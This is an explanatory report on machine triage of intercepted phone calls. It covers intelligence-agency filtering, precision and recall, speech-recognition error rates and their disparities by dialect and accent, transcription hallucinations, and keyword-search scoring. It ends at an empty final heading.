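# Machine screening of human speech: what decades of automated signals triage show

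## What machine screening of speech is and what the public record contains

Machine screening of speech is the use of computers to decide which recorded conversations a person should read or hear. Intelligence agencies screen intercepted telephone calls this way, and police forces and prisons screen calls they record. The sorting is called triage, and a machine's decision to pass a conversation to a person is called a flag. Conversations without a flag stay in storage or are deleted, usually without anyone having heard them.

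The practice is older than today's AI. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding work on speech recognition in the early 1970s. By 2009, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, had run a speech-to-text system at its headquarters for at least ten years. *The Computers Are Listening*, The Intercept's 2015 investigation of documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reports both.

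### One call, from interception to report

In or shortly before 2006, NSA analysts working on Persian-language counterterrorism intercepts searched their recordings for the words "negotiations" or "America". The software located a call in which an important Iranian target discussed the formation of the new Iraqi government, and the agency had the call transcribed word for word. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (Picone, 2006), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, presented the search as an example of success. It did not describe how the agency obtained the call or what happened to the transcript. Other sources describe the steps that usually come before and after such a search.

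Screening begins with interception. Modern networks carry many people's traffic on one channel, so equipment can seldom pick up a single call and nothing else. A machine therefore has to filter every item that passes the monitoring point, as the US National Research Council explained in its scientific review *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015). The filter may keep everything, or only items that fit a description, such as calls from one telephone number to one country.

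Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, gave an unusually detailed official account of filtering in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* on the foreign intelligence service, the BND. The BND's machines first discard data that is irrelevant for technical reasons. They then try to remove the communications of Germans and of people in Germany, whom this kind of surveillance may not cover. They compare what remains with a list of selectors, or search terms, which are either identifiers, such as telephone numbers, or words that occur in the content. The BND deletes all content that matches no selector.

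Speech needs further processing before anyone can search it. GCHQ's *Voice Fax User Group January 2008* (2008), a leaked note from the NSA's British counterpart, describes an NSA system that detected whether a recording contained speech, identified the speaker and the language, converted speech to text and searched by sound. A system may also rank what it finds. The Intercept found in the leaked documents that in 2006 NSA staff were developing a tool that used analysts' past behaviour to predict which intercepts would interest them. The NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)* reports that other staff were preparing automatic alerts for incoming calls that met set criteria.

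A person then reviews the selected material. At the BND, staff judge whether it is relevant, whether it intrudes on the core of private life, and whether it includes domestic communications that the filters missed. On average, they forwarded 260 items a day to the departments that use them. A forwarded item may be used in an intelligence report or sent to another agency in Germany or abroad.

The order of the steps varies. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), described a similar sequence of interception, selection, examination and use, but cautioned that real systems need not keep the stages separate or follow them in order. The software that found the Iranian call could check new recordings as they arrived, or it could run a query, which is a search of communications already collected, covering months of traffic.

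### Why agencies automate

The plainest reason for machine screening is that recordings outnumber listeners. Thomas Drake, a linguist who worked at the NSA until 2008, told The Intercept that the agency pushed hard after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to get more out of the voice traffic it was collecting. "There weren't enough ears," Drake said. Machine transcripts were imperfect, but analysts could search them. Kulman (2006), *Dealing With a 'Tsunami' of Intercept*, another article from the NSA newsletter, describes analysts as "drowning". It also describes two problems that more staff would not have solved. The agency could send back only a little of what it found at its collection sites, and it had very few queries that described valuable messages exactly. By then the NSA was about to install a system in Baghdad that was designed to index a million "cuts", or pieces of recorded voice,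 a day.

Volume is a problem even when a court has approved surveillance of particular suspects. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* records one narcotics wiretap in Massachusetts that picked up 315,815 messages in 98 days, or more than 3,000 a day. Wiretaps with reported costs averaged $92,963 each for installation and monitoring.

### Counting the errors

A screening system can flag an irrelevant conversation, which is a false positive, or fail to flag a relevant one, which is a miss. In voice matching, a false positive is a voice that the machine attributes to the wrong person, and a miss is a true match that it fails to flag. In an invented example, an agency has recorded 1,000 calls, of which 20 are relevant, and a machine flags 65.

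| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant calls | 16 | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Irrelevant calls | 49 (false positives) | 931 | 980 |
| All calls | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all calls that are relevant before any screening, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of relevant calls that the machine flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant calls that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are relevant, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. It is easy to confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flagged calls that are irrelevant. In this example, three out of four calls that reach a listener are irrelevant, and that proportion rises as relevant calls become rarer.

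Most systems produce a score and flag whatever lies above a chosen threshold. If the agency lowers the threshold so that the machine flags 18 of the 20 relevant calls and 98 of the 980 irrelevant ones, recall rises to 90% and precision drops to about 16%. Staff then have to listen to 116 calls instead of 65 to find two more relevant ones. Accuracy measures can't settle whether that is worthwhile, because it depends on how serious a miss is and who bears the burden of a false positive.

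Staff at the agency in the example listen to the 65 flagged calls, so they can calculate precision. The four misses are among the 935 calls that nobody has played, and someone would have to listen to a random sample of those to estimate how many misses there are. Similarly, if the software had failed to recognise the word analysts were looking for in the Iranian call, they would have had no reason to suspect that the call existed.

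### Identifier, content and voice

Systems can pick out a call by who is connected, by what the speakers say, or by how a speaker sounds. The first method uses identifiers, which are labels for the endpoints of a communication, such as telephone numbers or email addresses. It needs no understanding of speech. The BND mostly works this way, and the German government told the constitutional court that identifiers make up about 90% of the agency's selectors. Screening by identifier can fail when a number has changed hands or the target has bought a new telephone. It can also pick out irrelevant calls, since most of the people who call a suspect may be of no interest.

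Screening by content can find people whom an agency has not yet identified. This appealed to the NSA's language specialists, who in 2006, according to Kulman, were investigating ways to scan all voice data for keywords before any selection by telephone number. But the machine has to process everyone's speech, and each mistake in recognising a word can become a false positive or a miss.

Voice matching serves a different purpose, which is to find a known speaker on an unknown telephone. Biometric Update's *NSA voice recognition capabilities appear to be more advanced than previously thought*, a trade-press account of leaked documents, attributes this capability to the NSA. Voice matching requires a stored sample of the person's voice and does not indicate whether the conversation matters.

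Agencies combine these methods and may use different ones for text and speech. Under Upstream, an American programme that taps internet backbones, the NSA searched text traffic in bulk for selectors. The Intercept, citing the findings of an official oversight board, reported that the agency collected ordinary telephone calls only if they were to or from a target. Software could in principle have transcribed and searched the calls once they were in the NSA's databases, but it is unknown whether this happened.

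### Targeted wiretaps and bulk interception

A targeted wiretap starts from a suspect. In the United States a judge authorises it for up to 30 days at a time, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 1,735 such authorisations for 2025. Bulk interception starts from a channel or a network. The National Research Council defined collection as bulk if a significant portion of the retained data belongs to identifiers that were not targets when it was collected. This definition depends on the share of non-target data rather than the total amount, so the difference between bulk and targeted collection is one of degree. For example, a filter that keeps every email to or from one address is targeted, while one that keeps all mail from a large provider is bulk.

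The base rate of relevant speech should differ greatly between a wiretap and an international cable. People on a suspect's telephone have some connection to the suspect, but almost no one on an international cable does. A system that performs tolerably on a wiretap may therefore produce little except false positives on a cable.

Official counts also depend on how collection is defined. The National Research Council held that collection begins when communications are stored, so those that a machine scans and discards do not count. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to privacy applies from interception onwards, though it considered the intrusion slight when the authorities discard material at once and most serious when an analyst examines it. A government that reports only what it has collected under the Council's definition leaves out most of what its machines have screened.

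### What kind of evidence there is

Leaked documents are the best source on what agencies have built and on individual cases of use, but they are selective. The NSA newsletters come from people promoting their own programmes to colleagues, and Picone's article describes a success and no misses. The Intercept concluded that the documents establish the agency's capability to turn speech into text "but not the extent of its use". Most of the documents are also old. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, still relied on leaks, procurement requests and public statements to piece together how agencies use AI.

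Oversight bodies can see secret material, but they publish only what governments allow. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, did not mention speech-to-text in its public reports. Its chairman, David Medine, told The Intercept that the reports contained only information that the intelligence agencies had agreed to declassify. Official statistics mostly count activity. According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*, the American intelligence agencies' transparency report for 2025 gives numbers of foreign targets and of search terms about Americans, but no one can derive precision or recall from these. For wiretaps, the U.S. Code requires prosecutors to report roughly how many incriminating communications each tap intercepted and how many others. These figures are a rare official measure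 of a base rate, but they are incomplete, because the Administrative Office had no data from prosecutors for 329 of the 2025 authorisations.

Court judgments record facts that governments would not otherwise volunteer, and opposing parties can dispute them. In the German case, for example, the government submitted that its filter could match internet addresses to the right country with 98% certainty, which would leave 20,000 errors in every million addresses before the BND's further checks. The complainants disputed the filter's reliability, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht recorded that the number of communications wrongly sorted as foreign is unknown. But judges depend on what the agencies tell them, and the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that it was deciding on limited information.

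Field records of this sort can indicate how much irrelevant material a system selects, but they rarely include counts of what it misses. Janes (2020), citing the magazine *Der Spiegel*, reported that the BND could reach 1.2 trillion internet connections a day at a Frankfurt exchange and that filtering reduced them to about 150,000 communications. If staff examined all of those and forwarded every relevant one, the 260 items a day would imply a precision below 0.2%. This is a rough guess, since the two figures have different origins and may not describe the same flow. Recall can't be estimated even roughly, because the BND deletes content that matches no selector, so nobody can check what the selectors missed.

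Open technical evaluations solve that problem because the organisers have recordings with correct transcripts or known speakers, so they can count every error of either kind. But these recordings can differ from the speech that agencies monitor. The SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group's *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), a leaked review by specialists from British intelligence agencies, described the standard American test material as rather artificial conversations between paid speakers, often college students. When the NSA applied models built on such material to real American speech that it was monitoring, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) was about 20 percentage points higher. Retraining on recordings from the task itself removed about 13 of those points.

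Even the ranking of products can differ between official evaluations and intercepted speech. IBM had narrowly beaten a system from the company BBN in the latest official American evaluation. On intercepted speech, mostly with Northern Irish accents, BBN's system had an error rate of 63% and IBM's 82%, and BBN's got more words right in 58 of 59 files. The SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group suspected that the operators' experience explained part of the difference, because BBN's software had been in use on intercepts for years and the engineer helping with IBM's was new to the field. Recognisers have improved enormously since 2009, so these percentages are out of date. But outsiders still cannot easily repeat such a comparison. Steve Young, a speech researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept (2015) that nobody gets close to the NSA's real data without working for the agency and passing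 its vetting.

Vendor claims deserve the least weight until someone tests the product on the buyer's own recordings. The British comparison included a third system, from SAIL Labs of Vienna, which the company's developers had trained for the test. As far as the working group knew, this was the product's first objective evaluation. Its error rate was 101%, which is possible because added words also count as errors.

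Some parts of the chain have no public evidence on speech. The nearest substitute is evidence from email or from call records, which list who telephoned whom and for how long. This substitute is reasonable for screening by identifier, because a filter handles a telephone number in much the same way whatever the parties say. It may also be informative about human review and about the spread of a programme to new purposes, where the medium matters less than the institution. It is much weaker for screening by content, because a search term can be matched directly against the text of an email, but in a call it is useful only if the machine has recognised the word. Any figure from email or call records should therefore be labelled as such, because applying it to speech leaves out transcription errors.

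## How accurately machines transcribe speech, and whose speech they get wrong

Most screening of calls by content depends on speech recognition, the conversion of speech to text. The best recognisers now get about one word in twenty wrong on clear English, but they can get a third or more wrong on telephone calls in some languages, or when speakers mix languages.

### From sound to words

Until the late 2010s, most recognisers had separate parts that worked in sequence. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, described one that Microsoft built for telephone conversation. Software measured the energy in 40 frequency bands over 25 milliseconds of sound, and took a new measurement every 10 milliseconds. An acoustic model estimated how well each measurement fitted some 9,000 sound units, which are parts of vowels and consonants as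 they sound next to particular neighbours. A pronunciation dictionary linked these units to about 30,000 words. A language model, which had learned from text, estimated how probable each word was after the words before it. The program then searched for the word sequence W with the highest combined score for the audio A:

score(W) = P(A | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model gives the first factor, the probability of the sounds given the words. The language model gives the second, the probability of the words themselves, which distinguishes between sequences that sound alike. "Meet at the pier" gets a higher probability than "meat at the pier", but for the same reason the language model can cause a rare name to be replaced with a common word.

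Newer recognisers use a single neural network that maps the sound measurements directly to words. *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model for state-of-the-art results on Switchboard*, a 2020 paper, showed that such a network could beat the older design without a pronunciation dictionary. The network usually has an encoder, which converts the audio into a numerical representation, and a decoder, which writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the audio and the text so far. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, and in several of the most accurate ones the decoder is a large language model that was first trained on text alone. Such a decoder can write fluent sentences that have no basis in the audio.

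Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. In the same comparison, one freely available recogniser transcribed long English recordings at 1,000 times playback speed, with an error rate of 10.7%. At that speed, a single graphics processor could transcribe 24,000 hours of calls a day.

### Word error rate

To calculate the word error rate, researchers align the machine's transcript with a correct one and count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). They divide the total by N, the number of words in the correct transcript:

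WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a man says "I did not move the money on Friday" and the recogniser drops "not". That one deletion in eight words is an error rate of only 12.5%, but it turns his denial into an admission. If the recogniser had instead written "did not move money Friday", its three deletions would have raised the error rate to 37.5% but kept the meaning.

### Telephone conversation since the 1990s

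Researchers have usually tested transcription systems on two collections of American phone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while in CallHome, friends and relatives talk freely. CallHome is probably the better guide to intercepted private calls. The first reported error rate on Switchboard was around 78%.

| Year | Who or what transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
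| 1997 | Best overall system in the official US evaluation | 35.5% | 53.7% |
| 2016 | Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 2016 | Professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| 2021 | IBM's system | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| 2026 | Two recognisers for live use | 10.2–12.4% | 13.5–15.4% |

The rows for 2016 and 2021 share one set of test recordings. The others use different recordings, so they are only roughly comparable.

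Microsoft measured the human error rates by slipping the test calls into the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm, and concluded that its system had reached human parity. IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) disputed this, because expert transcribers who were asked for high-quality work made fewer errors than Microsoft had reported for humans. IBM's later record, reported by Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021), came from a combination of four networks. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) points out that most speakers in the Switchboard part of the test also appear in the training data, which makes that part easier than it looks.

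The 2026 figures are worse because those recognisers have to transcribe each word within a fraction of a second. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf, 2026) tested them with funding from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The recognisers got the first word of a speaker's turn wrong between 28% and 51% of the time, depending on the recogniser and how it handled pauses. These first words include one-word answers such as "no". An agency can avoid most of this problem by transcribing stored recordings, but not if it wants alerts during a call.

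Today's lowest average error rates come from easier material. Among the 86 systems on the leaderboard in March 2026, the lowest rate was 5.42% on short English clips and 7.32% on long recordings. The clips come from sources such as audiobooks, meetings, parliamentary speeches and companies' earnings calls, and the scoring removes fillers such as "um". Telephone lines typically carry only frequencies from 300 to 3,400 hertz. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026) explains that this removes some of the information that distinguishes speech sounds.

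*Responsible ASR* (2026) shows that the same technology can do much worse on real calls. On recordings of customers talking to support staff, off-the-shelf systems had error rates of 27% to 30% in English and 37% to 49% in Hindi. The researchers' own model, trained on calls of this kind, had error rates of 12.3% in English and 16.6% in Hindi. More than a decade earlier, the NSA had seen a similar benefit from retraining on its own intercepts. An agency's error rates may therefore be far lower than a product's published rates on the hardest test material if the agency has plenty of transcribed intercepts in the language, and far higher than the leaderboard rates if it does not.

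Speech recognisers can also fail on whispered speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) describes a test of nine dictation setups. The best setup had an error rate of 7.7% on whispered English, while another reached 61.1%, almost entirely because it left out words.

### Unequal errors by dialect and accent

An average over many speakers can hide large differences between them. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 snippets from each group, averaging 17 seconds and matched by length and the speaker's age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black men fared worst, at 41%. Arguably unusable transcripts, with more than half their words wrong, made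 up 23% of those for Black speakers and 1.6% of those for white speakers.

The higher error rates for Black speakers seem to come from the acoustic models, which were probably trained on too few recordings of Black speakers. When Black and white speakers said identical short phrases, the error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high. Differences in vocabulary and word order don't explain the gap. The recognisers' vocabularies included about 98–99% of the words that either group used, and Black speakers' word sequences were, on average, slightly easier for publicly available language models to predict.

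All the white speakers in the study lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region could explain some of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues doubted that region explained most of it, because errors rose with the number of African American dialect features in a snippet. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few such features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

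Those recognisers are now obsolete. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that extra training on speech selected by dialect cut one recogniser's disparity by a relative 38.9%. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews other tests, including one in the Pacific Northwest in which error rates were lowest for white speakers and higher for speakers of African American, Yakama and Chicano English. The leaderboard now includes the collection from which Koenecke and colleagues took their Black speakers, but the published average combines it with earnings calls and lectures. None of these sources repeats the 2020 comparison on current systems, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

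*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides better recent evidence on accents. It tested 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard American or British accent with the accent transcribed least accurately in each set. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again in the latest releases. New models sometimes did much worse than their predecessors on a minority accent, by as much as 65 points, while hardly changing on standard American speech. Using the worst accent in each set makes the gap larger than a typical speaker would experience, but most of the recordings were of people reading prepared text, which is easier to transcribe than conversation.

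When a screening programme transcribes one group's speech less accurately, the extra mistakes can lead mostly to misses or mostly to false positives, depending on the search terms and the recogniser. The group is therefore not necessarily flagged more often, but in either case what the machine selects is less closely related to what those people said.

### Mixed and little-recorded languages

Many bilingual people change language within a sentence. *CoSE-E* (2026) found that this significantly raised the word error rate in 39 of 62 comparisons. Without a preset language, Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, also transcribed only one of the languages and translated the rest into English. An analyst searching the transcript for a translated word in its original language would not find it.

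The errors are larger in spontaneous speech from Africa. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five recognisers on 61 hours of mixed speech in 16 African languages and language varieties. The best system averaged an error rate of 35.93%, and no system got below 24% in any language. Training aimed at African speech predicted accuracy better than model size or the number of languages a model nominally covered.

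The number of languages that speech recognisers nominally cover has grown very quickly. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, presented a family of models from Meta for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no recogniser had covered before. They measured errors by character because words are hard to compare across so many languages. The largest model got at most one character in ten wrong in 78% of the 1,570 languages in the main comparison. Among languages with less than ten hours of training recordings, only 36% met a similar standard.

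That standard is also lenient. If words have five letters and each wrong letter falls in a different word, a character error rate of 10% means that half the words are wrong. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports that the top-ranked system for Bambara, which is spoken mainly in Mali, had a word error rate of 47.5%. The test did not include telephone-quality speech or the French that Bambara speakers often mix in. An agency can now get some text from speech in almost any language, but in many languages, failing to find a word in the transcripts would be poor evidence that nobody said it.

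### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes invent whole phrases or sentences. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and others, 2024) tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or made up associations between people or things. That would be roughly 50 harmful transcripts in 13,000. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses.

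Later researchers have mostly tested recordings that contain no speech, so any text the system produces is invented. The rates are much higher than the 1% but not comparable with it, and they depend heavily on which sounds are used. Whisper's large-v3 model wrote text for 40.3% of the recordings in one 2025 test. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.88% on another set and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the network's internal activity. Other recognisers also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer systems did so for 25% to 29% of noise files, compared with 4.5% for the researchers' own model.

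Silence is common in recorded calls. If a system records each party on a separate channel, each channel is silent while the other person talks. Software can cut out the silences before transcription, and suitable settings also help. For example, *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) describes a run in which Whisper added no text after the end of the audio. But a buyer cannot tell from the word error rate whether these precautions are necessary, because N is zero for a recording without speech and the rate is undefined. In the dictation test, the setup with the lowest error rate on quiet English, 5.5%, was a version of Whisper that wrote text for every clip without speech.

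*Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can usually recognise and remove text that Whisper invents in the middle of real speech. This is plausible when they play the recording, but in triage a program may act on the transcript before anyone reviews it, and a language model that reads the transcript can add its own errors.

### Names, numbers, slang and negations

Investigators often need the few words that identify a person, state an amount or show whether someone refused. These words are too rare to affect the average error rate much. If names made up 17 of every 1,000 words in a set of calls, replacing every name with another word would add only 1.7 percentage points to a recogniser's error rate. Koenecke and colleagues saw the same effect. Recognisers regularly wrote the place name Humboldt as "humble" or "humbled", but removing all snippets with such difficult city names did not meaningfully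 change the study's results.

Names and numbers are also harder to transcribe than ordinary words. In *OSynth* (2026), a study of workplace meetings, names, numbers and technical terms accounted for about two thirds of the differences between the machine's transcript and the correct one. Giving the system a list of the organisation's jargon helped it recover some names, but numbers improved less. An agency could similarly supply the names of its known targets, but not those of accomplices it doesn't know about.

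Small words can matter just as much. Microsoft's 2016 system made most of its errors on short, common words. On the CallHome calls, it left out "I" 44 times and "he" 19 times, and it wrote "is" for "was" 12 times. Its most frequent substitution, made 45 times, replaced a hesitation such as "uh" with an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh". A reader could take that for agreement. Professional transcribers also left out many short words, but they seldom made this substitution.

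Machine transcription of slang is particularly hard to assess because researchers often remove or standardise slang before scoring. Koenecke and colleagues removed expletives and changed "tryna" to "trying to", since recognisers and human transcribers treat such words inconsistently. This made the comparison between speakers fairer, but the results show little about how well a machine would transcribe the street name of a drug.

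Several groups have proposed measuring errors in important words separately. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026) calculates the error rate for names only, and *KeyASRBench* (2026) checks whether whole key phrases appear intact in the transcript. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) counts errors in sums of money, and *Beyond WER* (2026) counts medical conversations in which the transcript reverses a negation, such as "fever" for "no fever". The leaderboard still ranks systems by average word error rate, so an agency choosing a recogniser from it would not know how often that recogniser gets names or negations wrong.

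## Finding keywords in recorded calls

If a speech recogniser writes the wrong word for a name, a search of the transcript will miss that name. Keyword spotting, which searches recorded speech for chosen words or phrases, can recover some of these misses by looking beyond the finished transcript. Its accuracy varies enormously with the language and the word, and even a correct match may reveal little about the conversation.

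### Rejected words and sequences of sounds

A speech recogniser scores many possible words for each moment of a recording, but puts only the highest-scoring combination in the transcript. Software can also save the rejected words in a network called a lattice, which records the time and probability of each possible word. Suppose a man says "petrol" and the recogniser gives "patrol" a probability of 60% and "petrol" 30%. Searching the transcript for "petrol" would miss the word, but searching the lattice would find it if the search's probability threshold were below 30%.

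*Rapid and Accurate Spoken Term Detection* (Miller, Kleber and colleagues, 2007) measured the benefit with a system from BBN, the company whose recogniser the NSA and GCHQ were using. Searching the lattice increased candidate words from about 10,700 to 86,400 per hour of English telephone speech. The system's score on a standard measure, explained below, rose from 0.75 to 0.85. In Levantine Arabic, where the recogniser made the most mistakes, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.41. The method depends on reliable probabilities because most of the extra candidates are wrong.

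A lattice contains only words from the recogniser's vocabulary, so a name missing from that vocabulary cannot appear even as a rejected alternative. The recogniser puts known words that sound similar in its place. The other method searches for sounds instead. Software converts the recording into a sequence of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, then works out how the search term is probably pronounced and looks for stretches of the recording that match closely. This can find names outside the vocabulary, but short names also match parts of other words, as "Ali" matches the end of "Somali". The phonemes are also often wrong, because the software has no neighbouring words to help identify them.

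BBN's system searched by sound only when a search term contained a word missing from the system's vocabulary. These searches gave uneven results. For Mandarin, the developers found no setting that did more good than harm, so the system returned nothing for such terms.

Adding words to the vocabulary works better where a suitable source exists. *Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting* (Gales, Knill and Ragni, 2017) describes a Pashto system that began with about 14,000 words. After its developers added several hundred thousand from the web, the score for search terms missing from the original list rose from 0.24 to 0.41. The transcripts' error rate fell only from 44.1% to 43.8%, so anyone judging the system by that rate would have missed the improvement. However, some languages have little text online, and a nickname that only a few people use is unlikely to appear there in any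 language.

Newer recognisers write words piece by piece, so they can in principle spell a name that was not in their training data. But *Massive Open-Vocabulary Keyword Spotting* (Barreiros, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that recognisers still do worse on words that were rare in their training data. Giving the recogniser a list of expected terms helps, but existing systems become too slow beyond a few hundred terms. The paper's system stores its data in up to 128 times less memory so that it can use far longer lists.

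In many languages a word changes its form with number, case or tense, so a search for one form can miss the others. *Induced Inflection-Set Keyword Search in Speech* (2019) tested software that generates the likely forms of a word and searches for all of them. Each extra form can recover missed words, but it also adds chances for error.

### Term-weighted value

The standard measure of keyword search comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which introduced it for a test in 2006. NIST counts a miss when the system fails to report a spoken keyword, and a false alarm when it reports a keyword that nobody said at that point. The measure, called term-weighted value, combines the two:

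TWV = 1 − average over keywords of (P_miss + 999.9 × P_FA)

P_miss is the share of a keyword's occurrences that the system misses. P_FA is the number of false alarms divided by the number of chances to make one. NIST counts those chances as the length of the recordings in seconds minus the number of times the keyword occurs.

For example, a word occurs 10 times in 10 hours of calls, and the system finds 8 of these occurrences and raises 9 false alarms. Ten hours are 36,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

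P_miss = 2 / 10 = 0.2

P_FA = 9 / (36,000 − 10) ≈ 0.00025

TWV = 1 − (0.2 + 999.9 × 0.00025) ≈ 0.55

A perfect system scores 1, and a system that returns nothing scores 0. About 3.6 false alarms an hour for each keyword cancel out the benefit of finding every occurrence, so a system with more than that scores below zero. The weight of 999.9 reflects assumptions about how common keywords are and how serious each kind of error is, and another user could reasonably choose a different weight. *KeyASRBench* points out the same difficulty with weighted transcription scores, where it is unclear whether an important word should count two, five or ten times as much as a filler word.

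All keywords have equal weight in the average score, so a rare name's single occurrence matters as much as all the occurrences of a common word together. Developers who want a high score therefore set lower thresholds for rare words. Under the rule that Miller and colleagues used, a system searching three hours of speech should report a possible match if its probability of being correct is above about 48% for a word expected to occur ten times, or about 8.5% for a word expected to occur once. An analyst using such a system would receive many doubtful matches for rare names.

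The average in NIST's score also excludes keywords that nobody says in the test recordings, so false alarms for those words don't count. On an ordinary day, many words on an agency's list may not occur in the calls it records, and every match for them is then a false alarm.

### Results by language

*English STD 2006 Results* (Fiscus, Ajot and Doddington, 2006) presents the scores of the eleven organisations that submitted English results to NIST in 2006. The best scores were 0.85 for broadcast news, 0.83 for telephone calls and 0.26 for meetings. Longer search terms seemed easier to find. *A Phonetic Search Approach to the 2006 NIST Spoken Term Detection Evaluation* (Wallace, Vogt and Sridharan, 2007) describes an entry that searched only sounds and scored 0.09 on telephone calls.

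A badly chosen threshold could greatly lower a system's score. One entry scored −6.19 on telephone calls because it raised so many false alarms. The US Defense Department, which includes the NSA, entered a system that scored −0.41 but would have scored 0.08 with the best possible threshold.

The intelligence research agency IARPA then funded Babel, a much larger programme on languages with few transcribed recordings. It ran from 2012 to 2016 and covered 25 languages, mostly using telephone conversations. Teams received between 3 and 80 hours of transcribed speech in each language, depending on the stage of the programme. The table compares BBN's 2006 results on telephone calls with those of a system that Cambridge University built for Babel.

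| Language | Test | Word error rate | Term-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | NIST 2006 | 14.9% | 0.83 |
| Mandarin | NIST 2006 | 31.7% | 0.38 |
| Levantine Arabic | NIST 2006 | 43.3% | 0.35 |
| Georgian | Babel | 49.2% | 0.60 |
| Dholuo | Babel | 46.0% | 0.55 |
| Amharic | Babel | 48.5% | 0.53 |
| Guarani | Babel | 51.1% | 0.50 |
| Mongolian | Babel | 55.9% | 0.41 |
| Javanese | Babel | 59.8% | 0.36 |
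| Igbo | Babel | 61.7% | 0.29 |

The error rates for 2006 come from BBN's practice recordings. The Babel scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. However, the Cambridge team scored higher on some languages by combining several systems, reaching 0.65 for Amharic and 0.50 for Javanese.

False alarms can only lower the score, so the Georgian system must have found at least 60% of a keyword's occurrences on average, even though about half the words in its transcripts were wrong. A keyword search can therefore be useful even when the transcript is barely readable. The Levantine Arabic score was lower despite a lower error rate, partly because NIST accepted only exact spellings and the correct transcripts spelled some words in several ways.

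NIST's *Open Keyword Search Evaluation*, or OpenKWS, opened this kind of test to outside teams and set a new "surprise" language each year, such as Vietnamese in 2013. Fiscus and Chen report that the teams had four weeks to build a system and one week to search for the keywords. By the end of Babel, systems could be built much faster, and Rubino says in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages* that the programme proved an effective keyword search could be built in one week. Rubino works for IARPA, and the table shows how much effectiveness could vary between languages.

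Recent research uses different recordings, so its results do not show how today's systems would score on the Babel calls. *CORD-KWS* (2026) presents a small neural network that converts a typed keyword and one second of sound into numerical representations and measures their similarity, moving along the recording in steps of a hundredth of a second. The error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent (the equal error rate) was about 0.6% when the wrong phrases sounded clearly different from the keyword and about 11.5% when they sounded similar.

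Even a 0.6% false alarm rate is high for continuous speech. If the system raised false alarms at that rate in every second of a recording, it would produce about 20 an hour for each keyword. To reduce them, an agency would have to raise the detection threshold and miss more keywords. *MALEFA* (2026), which proposes a way to train networks to avoid false alarms, still calls them "a major challenge".

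Researchers still use term-weighted value. *BEST-STD2.0* (2025), for example, uses it and tests words absent from the training data separately. *Low-resource keyword spotting using contrastively trained transformer acoustic word embeddings* (2025) addresses languages without transcribed speech, searching radio recordings in Luganda and Bambara. Its only labelled speech in those languages is recorded examples of the keywords.

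### From doubts in Europe to use by the NSA

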